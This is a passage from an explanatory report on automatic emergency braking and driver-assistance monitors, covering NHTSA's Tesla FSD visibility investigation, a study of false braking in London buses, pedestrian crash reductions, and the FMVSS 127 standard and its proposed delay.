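The same change to cameras in 2021 led Tesla to introduce a publicly known monitor. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company developed a "degradation detection system" to recognise when glare, dust or something similar had impaired the cameras, and to warn the driver. The driver is therefore the fallback. NHTSA doesn't explain how the system recognises impaired images, so it is unclear whether it compares them with training data.

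NHTSA's investigation covers about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. The agency identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes that it reviewed, the camera monitor didn't detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each the car had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

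The monitor and the driving software therefore failed together, as Littlewood and Rushby's argument would predict. Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras, so the glare that hid a vehicle from the software may also have disrupted the monitor's check on the cameras.

Nobody can calculate the monitor's error rates from these cases. NHTSA selected them because the cars crashed, so they leave out every timely warning and every needless one. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

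Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation.

### False braking in London buses

Drivers seldom complain about justified braking, so complaints are a poor guide to what share of a system's braking is false. Gong and Wang estimated that share using recordings from 20 Volvo buses on regular routes in London between December 2023 and May 2026. They searched 3,151 recordings, each covering roughly one driver's shift, and found 123 events in which the emergency-braking system was active, the bus was travelling faster than 10 km/h and the deceleration was at least 1.5 metres per second squared.

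They classified an event as false if it met either of two conditions from Transport for London's specification. The first is that the time to collision was too long to justify emergency braking:

time to collision > max(1.4 seconds, *v* ÷ 6)

Here *v* is the bus's speed in metres per second, and the 1.4-second minimum applies up to about 30 km/h. The second condition is that the driver didn't brake within 1.2 seconds of the system's activation. Of the 123 events, 21 met only the first condition, 21 met only the second and 21 met both. That makes 63 false events, or 51 per cent.

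The second condition is questionable, because emergency braking exists for drivers who fail to brake. If a bus stops for a cyclist its driver hasn't noticed, that success counts as a false alarm under this condition. Using the first condition alone would reduce the number of false events to 42, or 34 per cent.

The 51 per cent figure may also be too low. In 60 events, the radar showed no object ahead, so Gong and Wang couldn't calculate a time to collision. They counted 43 of these as justified only because the driver was braking. If all 60 were false, the number of false events would rise to 106, or 86 per cent.

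On the lowest estimate in this range, a veto by the monitor from the break-even table would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than 23 times as bad as a false alarm. On the highest estimate, the limit would be about 280 times.

In 38 of the 63 false events, the system was responding to a real object that the radar had detected. On average, the object was 10.6 metres ahead and the time to collision was 1.88 seconds. The specification's threshold was typically about 1.45 seconds, so by that standard the system had acted roughly 0.4 seconds too early. Waiting another 0.4 seconds would remove many of these false alarms, but at the average speed of 25 km/h the bus would travel about 3 of the 10.6 metres in that time. Waiting for more camera frames has the same drawback. An OOD detector would be a poor remedy, since the objects may have resembled the training data.

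Gong and Wang describe their recordings as *shadow-mode* data, which may not reproduce what happens when the system intervenes. They had video of only one event, which confirmed a real threat, so they couldn't check the false events visually. One bus accounted for 37 of the 123 events and 27 of the 63 false ones. Without that bus, the share of false events falls from 51 to 42 per cent, which suggests that a sensor, a software version or a route may have had a large effect.

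### What automatic braking prevents

Despite these false alarms, pedestrian emergency braking reduced the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent in research from before 2025 that IIHS cites. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, from a research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, breaks down the results of an IIHS study of nearly 1,500 crashes.

| Conditions | Reduction in pedestrian crashes |
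|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dark or twilight, with artificial lighting | 33% |
| Dark, without street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No difference |

These figures include the effects of any filters the manufacturers had installed. If a new veto cancelled 2 per cent of true alarms, spread evenly over the crashes that the system would otherwise prevent, the overall reduction would fall only from 27 to about 26.5 per cent. A change that small would be hard to detect in crash statistics, even if all the cancelled alarms concerned people in one kind of clothing.

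Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the lack of any benefit on unlit roads is serious. A veto can't help there, but it might help to improve night-time detection or add a second sensor that can trigger the brakes on its own.

### The American braking standard

In 2024 the US regulator NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which addresses both kinds of error and requires automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians in all new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph if a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

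In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in an automatic emergency braking test in which a pedestrian crosses the road from behind an obstruction (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). It also clarified the requirements for warning signals but rejected most of the other changes petitioners requested.

The standard also tests for false activation, as does NHTSA's separate 2023 proposal for heavy vehicles. Under that proposal, the vehicle must drive over a steel trench plate and between two parked vehicles without braking inappropriately, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA and FMCSA issue notice of proposed rulemaking requiring AEB systems*. The plate is harmless but reflects radar strongly, and the parked vehicles are close to the test vehicle's path but don't block it.

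Tests like these can expose a specific fault but can't show that false alarms are rare. Even if the two tests were a random sample of harmless situations, a vehicle that passed each once could still brake needlessly in up to 78 per cent of such situations, at 95 per cent confidence. Neither test recreates the sunlit roads and shadows in the Tesla complaints, so a car could pass both and still brake for shadows.

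The compliance date for most manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. For small-volume manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles, the date would move from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light.

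Manufacturers have objected to the standard since 2024. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety, and challenged it in court in January 2025. Harris and colleagues report that NHTSA had estimated the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the proposed extension an "unnecessary delay" that puts road users in further danger.

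Most new cars would still have automatic brakes during the delay. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit them to at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles. But the pledge requires much less than the standard. A car can qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, although many current systems do far better. The dispute is therefore mainly about how well the brakes must work at high speed and in the dark. In those conditions, a manufacturer that makes its system more sensitive to avoid missing hazards may also cause more needless braking. NHTSA has asked manufacturers and the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking before it decides.
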